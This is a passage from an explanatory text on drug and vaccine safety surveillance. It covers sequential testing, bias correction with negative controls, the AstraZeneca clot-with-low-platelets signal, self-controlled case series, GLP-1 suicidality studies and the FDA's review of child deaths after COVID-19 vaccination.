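In 16 of the 21 groups with an alarm, the estimate was lower at the end of the study than at the alarm. This is expected because a sequential test raises an alarm when the count is unusually high, and part of the excess is often due to chance. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes another example, in which Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared five times as common as expected soon after the launch of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, but the elevated risk did not persist. Safety staff should therefore not publish the ratio at the alarm as an estimate of the risk.

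Two of the anaphylaxis alarms, including the last one in the table, disappeared when Jeong and colleagues allowed for monthly changes in the background rate. The study also ran separate tests for each age group, vaccine type and dose. Each test had its own 5 percent false-alarm probability, and the team did not correct for the number of tests.

Colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall, raised no alarm. It served as a negative control outcome, an illness that the product almost certainly does not cause, included to check for bias. People with diverticulitis usually need prompt treatment, so the pandemic was unlikely to have changed how many sought care.

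However, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence against bias, because the study tested whether the relative risk exceeded a margin set above 1. Jeong and colleagues used the same margin for diverticulitis as for anaphylaxis, and their published LLRs for anaphylaxis correspond to a margin of 1.5. A bias that made every illness look 40 percent more common after vaccination would therefore probably not have raised an alarm for diverticulitis.

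### Why a correct threshold fails on biased data

MaxSPRT's 5 percent limit on false alarms accounts only for chance. Suppose the true background rate is 1.5 times the rate analysts use. A harmless vaccine then produces the same counts as one that raises the risk by half, so the power figures for a relative risk of 1.5 become false-alarm probabilities: 28 percent with $T=10$, 80 percent with $T=50$ and 98 percent with $T=100$. The probability rises because more data make the test better able to detect the error in the background rate.

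Better adjustment removes some of the bias. Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira (2025), in *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression*, extended MaxSPRT so that the risk can vary with characteristics such as age and sex. Their method works with the Poisson, binomial and conditional forms, and can account for seasons when comparing current with historical data. They describe how it could be used to monitor vaccines in the Canadian province of Manitoba. But regression can adjust only for what the records contain, so the bias remains if, for example, frail people get vaccinated first and the database has no measure of frailty.

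### Correcting bias with negative controls

A large set of negative controls can reveal bias from unrecorded causes. Empirical calibration, described in the section on background rates, uses such a set to correct a single comparison. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) combined empirical calibration with MaxSPRT. Its negative controls were 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C.

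The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the bias in the relative risk for every negative control, as in empirical calibration.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the logarithms of these biases, with a mean and a spread.
3. Simulate many runs of surveillance for a harmless vaccine. At each look, draw a bias from the distribution, multiply the expected count by it, and draw a random Poisson count around the result.
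4. Record the highest LLR in each run, and choose the critical value that only 5 percent of runs exceed.

The team repeats this at every look, so the critical value changes as more data on the negative controls arrive. They tested the method with nine monthly looks at American health records. They used the other negative controls to estimate the bias for each one. The table shows the share of negative controls that raised a false alarm.

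| Correction | Compared with the previous year's rates | Compared with other periods in the same people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative controls only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With historical rates, correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated looks did, and only both corrections together brought the false alarm rate close to 5 percent. The comparison within the same people had little bias to correct. Small differences between its false alarm rates mean little, because one outcome out of 93 changes a rate by 1.1 percentage points.

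Yet comparison with past rates is the more common design. Of the 18 vaccine studies in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, 14 used historical rates, and only six followed up with a more robust study. Historical rates are attractive because several years of data are available on the first day of surveillance, even for rare illnesses. OHDSI's *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data* quotes a researcher who worked on the earlier test of historical comparisons and who advises treating any alarm from this method as a probable false positive until a stronger study confirms it.

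In *Bayesian safety surveillance with adaptive bias correction*, Bu, Schuemie and colleagues replaced MaxSPRT with a model that analyses the outcome of interest together with the negative controls. The model subtracts the estimated bias from the apparent effect and accounts for uncertainty about the size of that bias. At each look, analysts use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the vaccine increases the risk, and they raise an alarm when this probability passes a threshold such as 95 percent. Unlike with MaxSPRT, they don't have to fix the number and timing of looks in advance.

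The team tested the method on six American databases covering more than 360 million patients. They reported a false-alarm rate of about 27 percent for MaxSPRT and about 5 percent for the Bayesian method. With both methods set to the same false-alarm rate, the Bayesian one had more power to detect relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 4.

The gap in false alarms mostly supports correcting for bias, and only partly supports using Bayesian statistics. The MaxSPRT in that comparison had no bias correction, and Schuemie and colleagues reached a similar false-alarm rate of 5.4 percent by adding negative controls to MaxSPRT. The Bayesian method's clearer advantages are its flexible schedule and a result that is easier to interpret than a p-value.

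Like the calibration of a single comparison, both corrections make some real harms harder to detect. They also assume that the bias for the outcome of interest resembles the biases for the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. News reports about myocarditis could break that assumption, because doctors may then test more vaccinated patients for it but have no reason to record more cases of a negative control such as bruised toes.

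## When the total is normal but one kind of case is not

Every method so far depends on which cases analysts count together. In early March 2021, European regulators counted all blood clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and found no excess. Within ten days they were investigating one rare kind of clot, and in April they concluded that a causal link with the vaccine was plausible.

### From all clots to one kind

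Austria suspended one batch of the vaccine on March 7 after several reports of clots. The next day, an observed-to-expected analysis found no increased risk of clotting events overall, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021). Denmark still paused the vaccine on March 11, and other countries followed.

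AstraZeneca's own figures looked even better, with 15 reports of deep vein thrombosis against 705 expected and 22 of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) against 862. EMA's safety committee called this reassuring but of limited value, because the company had not stated its risk window, separated the results by age or tested the effect of missing reports. The ratio of reported to expected cases, about 0.02, is too low to be believable because no vaccine prevents 98 percent of clots. The comparison must have missed most of the clots that occurred.

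Dutch safety staff saw a higher ratio and drew a different conclusion. Reports of pulmonary embolism after the vaccine were close to the background rate. Because some cases always go unreported, the staff treated this as a possible signal, according to the Dutch Ministry of Health's *Overview adverse events COVID19 M&E meeting* (2021).

On March 13, Norway alerted other countries to three patients aged 30 to 49 who had cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the large veins that drain the brain (a "sinus clot" from here on). All three also had thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the platelets that help blood to clot. Two days later, Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut described seven similar patients, six women and a man, who had fallen ill 4 to 16 days after vaccination. All six women had sinus clots, and two of the patients with sinus clots had died. A first German calculation showed more sinus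 clots than chance would explain.

On March 18, EMA's committee announced two conclusions that could seem contradictory: AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine did not increase the overall risk of clotting disorders, but very rare cases of unusual clots with low platelets had followed vaccination (Belgium's medicines agency, FAMHP, *Coronavirus benefits of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca still outweigh the risks*).

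### How extra cases disappear in a broad category

EMA published the number of people vaccinated by March 7 in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and the background rates it used, which came from Italian health records. The formula for expected counts then gives these figures for a 14-day risk window:

| Age | People vaccinated | Expected clotting events of all kinds | Expected sinus clots |
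|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 212,000 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| 30–49 | 2,134,000 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 50–59 | 1,429,000 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 60–69 | 1,191,000 | 195 | 0.59 |
| 70–79 | 310,000 | 108 | 0.23 |
| 80 and over | 227,000 | 179 | 0.13 |
| **All** | **5.5 million** | **665** | **3.0** |

Suppose the vaccine causes 12 extra sinus clots among these people, and doctors report every clot of every kind.

| | All clotting events | Sinus clots only |
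|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 665 | 3.0 |
| Average count with 12 extra cases | 677 | 15 |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) | 5.0 (2.8 to 8.2) |
| Extra cases needed for 80% power | about 66 | about 6 |

The total typically varies by about 26 cases up or down through chance alone, so 12 extra cases make almost no difference to it. But the same 12 cases multiply the number of sinus clots by five.

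The total was even less informative in practice. By March 16, EMA's database held only 191 reports of clotting events from these countries, less than a third of the 665 expected. Hundreds of clots could have gone unreported, far more than the excess analysts were looking for.

Including older people diluted the signal further, because people over 60 made up 31 percent of those vaccinated but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected clots. But counting only clots in younger people would not have been enough to reveal the signal. If all 12 extra cases were in people under 50, that group would have had 85 clots of all kinds against 73 expected, a difference that chance could easily produce.

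EMA repeated its analysis of sinus clots with reports up to March 22. It published ratios and intervals, from which the counts in this table follow:

| Age | Expected within 14 days | Observed within 14 days | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.15 | 5 | 34 (11 to 78) |
| 30–49 | 1.8 | 17 | 9.4 (5.5 to 15) |
| 50–59 | 0.76 | 11 | 15 (7.3 to 26) |
| 60–69 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 (0.01 to 6.2) |
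| 70–79 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 (0 to 6.9) |
| 80 and over | 0.25 | 0 | 0 (0 to 15) |
| **All** | **4.4** | **34** | **7.7 (5.4 to 11)** |

The zero counts in older people don't rule out a raised risk. So few people over 70 had received the vaccine that even a sixfold risk could have produced no cases.

One EU country objected that the Italian rates were imprecise and two to three times as high as Spain's. But a high background rate makes an excess look smaller. The true rate would have to be more than five times the Italian one to account for the excess. For people aged 30 to 49, that would be around 100 cases per million a year, whereas Dutch and Australian studies had found 13 and 16 per million among adults.

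EMA also counted the 18 sinus clots with reported low platelets separately. Nobody had a background rate for the combination, so EMA compared them with the same 4.4 expected cases. The resulting ratio of 4.1 was probably far too low. If one in ten ordinary sinus clots came with low platelets, the expected count would be 0.44 and the ratio 41.

### What clinicians noticed

Patients with low platelets usually bleed, but these patients also had large clots, often in unusual places such as the brain or the veins around the bowel and liver. Of the first 18 cases of clots in the brain's venous sinuses that EMA reviewed, 12 also had low platelets. One man in his thirties had a fever and aches the day after vaccination, then a severe headache on day 9. His platelet count fell to between 10 and 15 billion per litre, about a tenth of the lower limit of normal, and he died the next day.

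Many patients had also felt ill for two or three days after the injection, recovered, and then deteriorated rapidly between about day 6 and day 12. An immune response to the vaccine could plausibly take that long to develop.

A haematologist advising EMA noticed that the cases resembled heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin. Patients with this reaction make antibodies against a platelet protein, platelet factor 4, when it is bound to heparin. The antibodies activate platelets, which are used up forming clots, so the patient has both clots and a low platelet count. Symptoms typically begin 4 to 10 days after heparin treatment starts. The vaccinated patients had not received heparin before their clots, but doctors could test their blood for the same antibodies.

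The patients' ages were weaker evidence than they seemed. Ordinary sinus clots also mostly affect young adults, at an average age of 35, and are about twice as common in women as in men. EU countries had given the vaccine mainly to people under 60. A cluster of sinus clots in young women could therefore have been a coincidence, but the patients' low platelets were much harder to explain that way.

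### Why Germany had eleven times the British rate

By mid-March, Germany had received about 4 reports of sinus clots with low platelets per million doses. The UK had 4 possible cases after 11 million doses, or 0.36 per million. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the German rate came from seven cases, its 95 percent interval would run from 1.6 to 8.2 per million, while the British interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

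One likely reason is age. Britain had vaccinated its oldest residents first, whereas Germany had used this vaccine mostly in younger adults. If the reaction is more common in younger people, the two countries would have different rates even with perfect reporting.

The other reason is that the UK regulator had not yet asked doctors to look for the combination. It called for reports around March 18. The Commission on Human Medicines' *Update COVID-19 Vaccines and risk of thromboembolic events with concurrent thrombocytopenia* (2021), a paper for the regulator's expert advisers, lists 20 cases of clots in the veins of the brain with low platelets by March 21. In five days, cases had risen fivefold, while doses had risen by less than half, to 15.8 million. Some recently vaccinated people had only just fallen ill, but much of the increase must have come from better reporting.

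The British paper still concluded that the reporting rate was no higher than the background rate of sinus clots, 5 to 16 per million a year. But that background rate covers a full year, while the British cases began 5 to 16 days after vaccination, a window of about 16 days. Over 16 days, 15.8 million people would have between 3.5 and 11 sinus clots by chance, counting those with and without low platelets, and the paper listed 18 with low platelets.

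### How choosing afterwards creates an excess

Narrowing the category revealed a real harm here, but narrowing after seeing the cases can also make a harmless product look dangerous. Suppose analysts divide clots after a harmless vaccine into ten types and six age bands, with 0.5 cases expected in each of the 60 groups. Any one group has a 1.4 percent chance of three or more cases. The chance that at least one group does is

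$$1-(1-0.0144)^{60} = 58\%$$

An analyst who reports only that group can truthfully say it has at least six times the expected number of cases, with a p-value of 1.4 percent. That statement will badly mislead readers who don't know about the other 59 groups.

Choosing the risk window after seeing the onset dates, as in the earlier example of days 3 to 5, has the same effect. EMA listed the day of onset for the first 18 sinus clots. With the same people vaccinated, the choice of window changes the ratio considerably:

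| Days counted | Cases included | Ratio compared with the 14-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 6 | 0.67 times |
| 1 to 14 | 18 | 1 |
| 6 to 13 | 16 | 1.56 times |

A one-week window would have missed most of the cases, and a window of days 6 to 13 would have raised the ratio by more than half without adding any cases.

EMA's analysts looked at sinus clots because of the Norwegian and German patients, so their result also needed some allowance for searching. Chance was still not a credible explanation. If 4.4 cases are expected, the probability of seeing 34 or more is less than one in a billion billion. Even if the analysts had searched a million categories and reported only the most extreme, the probability of such a result would be below one in a trillion.

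That calculation doesn't correct for biased reporting. The number of sinus clots in EMA's database rose from 18 on March 16 to 62 on March 22, after heavy publicity, and EMA couldn't tell how much of the rise came from more reporting rather than more illness.

The evidence that cases were concentrated in women was weaker. Of the 61 patients with sinus clots whose sex was known, 49 were women. But several countries estimated that women had received 60 to 65 percent of doses, so the rate in women would be 2.2 to 2.7 times the rate in men. Ordinary sinus clots are also more common in women, by a similar ratio. In Britain, 11 of the 20 patients with clots in the brain were women. AstraZeneca estimated from British exposure data that, among people under 50, clots with low platelets were slightly more common in men, at 3.7 per million compared with 2.7 in women.

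### Fixing the definition and testing it on new cases

Safety staff can limit this kind of searching by listing adverse events of special interest before a product's release, which prevents analysts from choosing a category to fit the data. The list for AstraZeneca's vaccine included thrombocytopenia, venous clots and strokes as separate entries, so a search might not identify patients who had both clots and low platelets. The search terms included "cerebral venous thrombosis" but not "cerebral venous sinus thrombosis", which EMA's committee had to add. Clots in the veins around the bowel and liver were missing too. Even with a list, someone has to read individual reports to find a harm that nobody anticipated.

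Once a new pattern appears, investigators need a case definition before they count more cases. The British paper suggested any clot in a vein or artery with a platelet count below 150 billion per litre. EMA's outside experts, meeting on March 29, thought the best definition was still unknown but should not be limited to sinus clots. The March 22 data support them. EMA had identified 57 patients with low platelets and clots anywhere, but only 33 with low platelets and sinus clots, so the narrower definition would have missed about 24 patients.

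Dropping the platelet requirement would instead mix patients who have the new syndrome with patients who have ordinary clots. Among patients with sinus clots, 36 percent of those with reported low platelets had died, compared with 7 percent of the rest. This suggests two different illnesses, although doctors may also have recorded platelet counts more carefully in the sickest patients. Patients with no recorded platelet count may still have had low platelets. In the British series, 18 of 28 cases lacked enough information for reviewers to judge whether the vaccine was responsible.

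A standard definition helps investigators in different countries count the same thing. EMA's experts wanted help from the Brighton Collaboration, an international group that writes case definitions for vaccine safety. Analysts also need to apply the definition to the background data. Otherwise they face the problem EMA had when it compared sinus clots with low platelets to a rate for all sinus clots.

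The cases that suggested a hypothesis can't independently test it, so investigators should fix the definition, set those cases aside and count new ones. Mid-March 2021 provides a rough example. EMA suspected a link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and two narrow categories of cases, sinus clots and disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form throughout the body and use up platelets and clotting proteins. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca benefits still outweigh the risks despite possible link* (2021) reported five cases of the second condition among people under 50, when fewer than one was expected.

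Six days later there were 44 more reports of sinus clots but none of disseminated intravascular coagulation, and EMA no longer found a signal for disseminated coagulation. One country objected that most of the expected cases were in people who were already seriously ill, while the reported patients had been young and healthy. Specialists also thought that at least one of the original patients had actually had the heparin-like syndrome. A few cases of the real reaction may therefore have been misclassified as disseminated coagulation.

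New spontaneous reports are a weak test, since doctors send them in partly because they suspect the vaccine. Records that capture every clot are better. In early April, two countries shared preliminary results from such records for the 28 days after a first dose. They showed more sinus clots than expected, and more venous clots in general. If that is correct, the overall total looked normal in March partly because doctors had not reported many ordinary clots.

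The company's planned follow-up studies could not settle the question. They would enrol 40,000 vaccinated people in Europe and the United States, too few to expect even one case if the risk was below 1 in 40,000.

### The April conclusions and later estimates

On March 31, EMA's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* still described a causal link as "not proven" but "possible". A week later, the agency's safety committee called the link at least a reasonable possibility and added clots with low platelets to the vaccine's label as a very rare adverse reaction. It cited the consistent pattern across countries, the timing and the resemblance to the heparin reaction. Laboratories had found high levels of antibodies to platelet factor 4 in the patients they first tested, although one country reported five patients without them. Similar cases after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus,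 soon led the United States to pause its use.

The committee's first draft of the warning listed clots with or without low platelets. Several countries objected that the evidence supported only clots with low platelets, and the final text was limited to those. Clots alone became a potential risk for further study. AstraZeneca opposed listing the reaction at all, arguing that its trials had shown no imbalance, but the trials were far too small to reveal a reaction this rare.

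Estimates of the risk rose as doctors learned what to look for. In late March 2021, AstraZeneca had 66 reports of clots with low platelets from 28.5 million doses given in Europe, or about 2.3 per million doses. Later that year, estimates were closer to 10 per million vaccinated people, and about 20 per million for British adults under 50. EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* compared the risk with the vaccine's benefits in each age group and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk for adults of all ages.

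At a rate of 10 cases per million, the 5.5 million people vaccinated by March 7 would have had about 55, on top of the 665 clots expected by chance. Even if doctors had reported every clot, an analysis of the total would have had about a one in three chance of missing the increase.

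## Testing whether the product caused the harm

The clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine were so unusual that doctors could recognise the reaction in single patients. But most signals concern illnesses that look the same whatever caused them, such as strokes or suicidal thoughts. Investigators usually test these signals in four steps.

| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
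| Check the data | The reports describe real, separate cases that began after exposure | Whether the product caused any of them |
| Review the cases | The diagnosis, and whether another cause is obvious | How many cases would have happened anyway |
| Look at time to onset | Whether cases bunch together when a reaction would be expected | Whether the bunching comes from biology or from reporting habits |
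| Run a controlled study in other data | The relative risk and the likely number of extra cases | Which patients the product harmed |

Staff first merge duplicate reports, correct dates, recalculate the alarm and check whether the harm is already known. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the product label is an imperfect guide to known harms, because labels list some reactions without real evidence and differ between countries. These checks and a first clinical reading of the reports make up what specialists call signal validation.

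Case review can mislead if doctors review only the exposed patients. Suppose a database shows 30 cases in the three weeks after vaccination and 20 in a comparison period of the same length, a ratio of 1.5. Doctors read the 30 records and confirm 15. Comparing those 15 with the 20 unreviewed cases gives a ratio of 0.75, so the excess seems to disappear. If they also read the other 20 and confirm ten, the ratio is 1.5 again. Ideally, the reviewers don't know which patients had received the product.

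If a product is harmless, the onset of cases should be spread evenly over the weeks after exposure. If ten cases occur in six weeks, seven or more will fall in the first week by chance only about 0.03 percent of the time. In a letter, Johnson (2026), a Republican senator who chairs an investigations subcommittee, stressed that 24 percent of the deaths reported to VAERS after COVID-19 vaccination occurred within two days. People's readiness to report early illnesses could produce that pattern on its own. A delay that fits a known mechanism, as with RotaShield, is harder to explain this way, and so is a cluster in records that capture every case.

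The controlled study should use other data because the count that raised the alarm was probably high partly by chance.

### Judging a single case

In individual causality assessment, reviewers judge whether a product caused one patient's illness. The most widely known scheme comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). FDA staff set out its criteria in a December 2025 review that Johnson released with his letter:

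| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; event returns on resuming, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response to stopping; no need to resume |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing |
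| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not considered |

"Certain" also requires a specific, recognisable disorder or drug effect. Two other categories cover reports that still need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

Pharmacologists call stopping a drug "dechallenge" and restarting it "rechallenge." A rash that clears when a patient stops a drug and returns with the next tablet is strong evidence that the drug caused it, because rashes rarely follow that schedule on their own. The test is much weaker for symptoms that come and go. Suppose low mood lifts within two weeks in 60 percent of people whatever they do, and returns within another two weeks in 20 percent of those. Twelve percent of patients who stop and restart a harmless drug will show the same pattern of recovery and relapse. Neither step is possible after a death, and dechallenge is impossible for vaccines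 because a dose can't be withdrawn once given.

A more basic weakness concerns events that also occur without the product. If the relative risk is $R$, the share of exposed cases that the product caused is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

RotaShield multiplied the risk about thirtyfold in the days after a first dose, so it caused about 97 percent of the cases among recipients in that period. In the earlier example, the drug adds 90 heart attacks to an expected 3,000, so it causes about 3 percent of the total. Measuring that share takes a controlled study, because a reviewer could read all 3,090 records, find smokers and people with diabetes throughout, and rate nearly every case "possible" without learning which 90 the drug caused, or even whether it caused any.

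Experts also disagree about the same records. The FDA reviewers acknowledged that no method of individual assessment has proved reliable and reproducible, and they decided each case as a group to reduce this variation.

### Comparing people with themselves

The self-controlled case series uses only people who had the event. Analysts divide each person's time into a risk period soon after exposure and a control period, then compare the event rates in the two.

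Suppose 48 people in a database had a stroke within 84 days of a vaccination:

| Period | Length | Strokes | Strokes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk period, days 1 to 21 | 21 days | 20 | 0.95 |
| Control period, days 22 to 84 | 63 days | 28 | 0.44 |

The relative risk is $0.95/0.44 = 2.1$, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 3.8. At the control rate, about nine strokes would have occurred in the first 21 days, so the vaccine may have caused the other 11.

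The method works because each person's underlying risk cancels out. Let person $i$ have a daily stroke rate of $\lambda_i$ in the control period, of length $t_0$, and $R\lambda_i$ in the risk period, of length $t_1$. If that person has one stroke, the probability that it falls in the risk period is

$$\frac{R\lambda_i t_1}{R\lambda_i t_1+\lambda_i t_0}=\frac{R\,t_1}{R\,t_1+t_0}$$

A heavy smoker with high blood pressure has a much larger $\lambda_i$ than a healthy neighbour, but their strokes divide between the periods in the same proportions. The comparison therefore removes confounding by any factor that stays constant within a person, even an unrecorded one.

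It does not remove confounding by factors that change over time. If the risk period fell in midwinter, when strokes were 20 percent more common, the true relative risk in the example would be 1.8 (interval 1.0 to 3.2). Analysts can adjust for season and age, but rarely for a cold caught the week before.

The event can also affect later exposure. People who have just had a stroke often put off vaccination, so the weeks before a vaccination contain unusually few strokes. Counting those weeks as control time makes a harmless vaccine look dangerous. Analysts can leave those weeks out or, as in the example, use only the time after vaccination. Studying deaths requires a modified version of the method because death ends the observation period. The design suits only harms that start soon after exposure and then subside. It would not work for a cancer that develops over ten years, or for a drug that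 people take every day without a break.

### A stroke alarm that faded

On January 13, 2023, the CDC and FDA announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had detected a safety signal for ischaemic stroke in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster. Researchers had compared people in the first 21 days after their booster with people who, on the same date, were 22 to 42 days past theirs. Of about 550,000 recipients, 130 had a stroke in the first 21 days. The relative risk was 1.92 at first and had dropped to 1.47 (interval 1.11 to 1.95) by early January.

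The agencies saw no similar excess in Medicare claims, veterans' records, VAERS or Pfizer's database, and kept recommending the booster. In a March 2026 letter, Johnson (2026) accused the government of failing to immediately warn the public about a serious adverse event after this booster.

The follow-up was a self-controlled case series in Medicare, which covers most Americans over 65. *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (Lu et al., 2024) studied 5.4 million people who had received Pfizer's or Moderna's bivalent booster, 11,001 of whom had a stroke within 90 days. It compared stroke rates in days 1 to 21 and days 22 to 42 with the rate in days 43 to 90. The relative risks ranged from 0.72 to 1.12 across brands, periods and types of stroke, and none showed a significant increase. The study included many more strokes than the Datalink had, so it should easily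 have detected a relative risk of 1.47.

One raised risk remained, among people who had received Pfizer's booster on the same day as one of the stronger flu vaccines given to older adults. Their relative risk of non-haemorrhagic stroke (mostly ischaemic stroke) was 1.20 in days 22 to 42 (interval 1.01 to 1.42), or about three extra strokes per 100,000 doses. But the original signal concerned days 1 to 21, and a study with this many comparisons will probably produce a few significant results by chance. When the team analysed the stronger flu vaccines separately, the relative risk in the same period was also slightly raised (1.09, interval 1.02 to 1.17). If this small effect is real, it may come from the flu vaccine.

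### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023, Iceland's medicines regulator told the European Medicines Agency about three patients who had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves while taking semaglutide or liraglutide. Millions of people were already using these GLP-1 drugs, and European regulators soon had about 150 similar reports to review. Individual reports could do little to show whether the drugs were responsible, because suicidal thoughts are common and fluctuate, and obesity and diabetes are both associated with depression. People also take the drugs continuously for months, which leaves few periods off the drug for a self-controlled study to use as a comparison.

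In *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, Schoretsanitis and colleagues (2024) found a signal for suicidal thoughts with semaglutide (reporting odds ratio 1.45, interval 1.18 to 1.77) but not with liraglutide. News coverage and users' prior mental health could both have contributed to the signal.

Researchers then compared people starting a GLP-1 drug with people starting another treatment for the same condition. In *Association of semaglutide with risk of suicidal ideation in a real-world cohort* (2024), Wang and colleagues studied 240,618 Americans with overweight or obesity. First-time suicidal thoughts appeared in the records of 0.11 percent of semaglutide users within six months, compared with 0.43 percent of people on other weight-loss drugs. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for how long each person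 was followed, was 0.27. Semaglutide is unlikely to prevent nearly three-quarters of suicidal thoughts. Some of the comparison drugs, such as bupropion and topiramate, themselves carry warnings about suicidal thoughts, and doctors may choose bupropion for patients who are already depressed.

The British study *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and risk of suicidality among patients with type 2 diabetes* (Shapiro et al., 2025) compared new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of DPP-4 inhibitors, another kind of diabetes drug. Before adjustment, GLP-1 users had about twice the rate of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide (hazard ratio 2.08). After adjustment for differences such as weight and psychiatric history, the hazard ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.23). Differences between the patients prescribed each drug therefore explained almost all of the apparent doubling.

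Deaths are recorded more consistently but are much rarer. In *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*, Ueda and colleagues (2024) followed 124,517 people in Sweden and Denmark who started GLP-1 receptor agonists and 174,036 who started SGLT2 inhibitors, which also treat diabetes. There were 77 suicides in the GLP-1 group and 71 in the SGLT2 group, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.25 and a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.88. The result is compatible with up to 16 extra suicides per 100,000 users a year.

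In April 2024 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. Australia's regulator also found no causal link, but in December 2025 it extended a warning to the whole class as a precaution. A month later, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the weight-loss versions, based on the trials and records described earlier. The remaining uncertainty is greatest for people with serious mental illness, because many of the trials excluded them.

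### The FDA's attribution of child deaths

On November 28, 2025, Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told staff that at least ten children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He wrote in the memo, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025), that career staff had reached this number from 96 deaths reported to VAERS. He called their coding conservative and said the real number was higher. He also wrote that American vaccine regulation might have harmed more children than it saved. CBS News noted that he gave no data, in *FDA official, without providing data, claims link between COVID-19 vaccines and pediatric deaths*.

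The staff review, dated a week later and made public in May 2026, counted seven cases instead of ten:

| WHO-UMC category | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

Medical officers read the available records and autopsy reports and decided each case by consensus, with advice from a paediatric cardiologist on the heart cases. All seven children died of heart conditions. Five had myocarditis, which the vaccines were already known to cause.

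The case of a 16-year-old boy, found dead in bed four days after his second dose, shows how hard these judgements were. His autopsy report attributed his death to post-vaccination stress cardiomyopathy, a heart injury linked to stress hormones. CDC pathologists found myocarditis and DNA from parvovirus B19, a virus that can cause myocarditis but also persists harmlessly in many hearts. The pathologists who had published the case replied that the virus was incidental. The FDA group rated the death "possible".

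House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) objected that the memo implied causation without any published analysis. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths* added that FDA staff had already examined the reports and found that the vaccine was not to blame. This second objection is doubtful because, according to the staff review, routine monitoring does not usually assign a cause to individual cases.

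After the review became public, CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal* went further, arguing that Prasad had turned "possible" into "caused". He had written that all categories from "possible" to "certain" are broadly considered related to the product. The staff had warned against this reading because a "possible" case may have another equally likely explanation. The piece also disputed that the coding was conservative, since the reviewers kept five deaths in the "possible" category despite documented alternative explanations.

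A rough calculation suggests that Prasad's claim that some children died from the vaccine is much better supported than his figure of "at least ten". Suppose each "possible" death had a 50 percent chance of being due to the vaccine and each "probable" death an 80 percent chance, independently of one another. There would then be a 99.9 percent chance that the vaccine caused at least one of the seven deaths, but only a 2 percent chance that it caused all seven. The expected number would be about four. The reviewers cautioned that their categories do not measure probability, so these figures are only an illustration.

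Underreporting has the opposite effect, as Prasad argued, but nobody knows how large that effect is. During the emergency authorisation, vaccine providers had to report every death after vaccination, whatever they thought the cause, so deaths may have been reported more completely than most events. The raw number of deaths is also weak evidence that the vaccine caused them, because some people would have died in that period anyway. The staff review cites a rate of sudden cardiac death of 0.3 to 3.6 per 100,000 people under 35 a year. At that rate, between 2 and 21 such deaths would occur by chance in the three weeks after every 10 million doses.

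The critics' reassuring evidence also has a gap. CIDRAP cites 333 young American patients with myocarditis after vaccination, none of whom died of heart problems. By the rule of three, the risk of death could still be as high as 0.9 percent, and a study of hospital patients would not include a boy who died in bed at home. CIDRAP also cites an English study of 5.1 million children that found no excess of myocarditis at ages 5 to 11. This weakens the "probable" rating of a 7-year-old's death, though a study of that size could easily miss a single case.

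Prasad's defenders point out that the count of ten deaths came from career staff. Tracy Beth Høeg, who began the investigation while an FDA adviser, cites internal emails in *new information on 10 deaths in children* in which the staff rated ten deaths probably or possibly related to the vaccine. A letter from Johnson (2026) confirms that the staff had moved three deaths to "unlikely" or "unassessable" by December 5. *Two Girls Dropped From FDA's Death Count*, Hart's article in a partisan newsletter, describes two of the changes. One girl had no available autopsy report and had died more than 28 days after her dose. The other had parvovirus in her heart, and the reviewers disagreed at length about what it meant. Prasad objected that they had cleared the vaccine by pointing to a virus often found incidentally in child autopsies.

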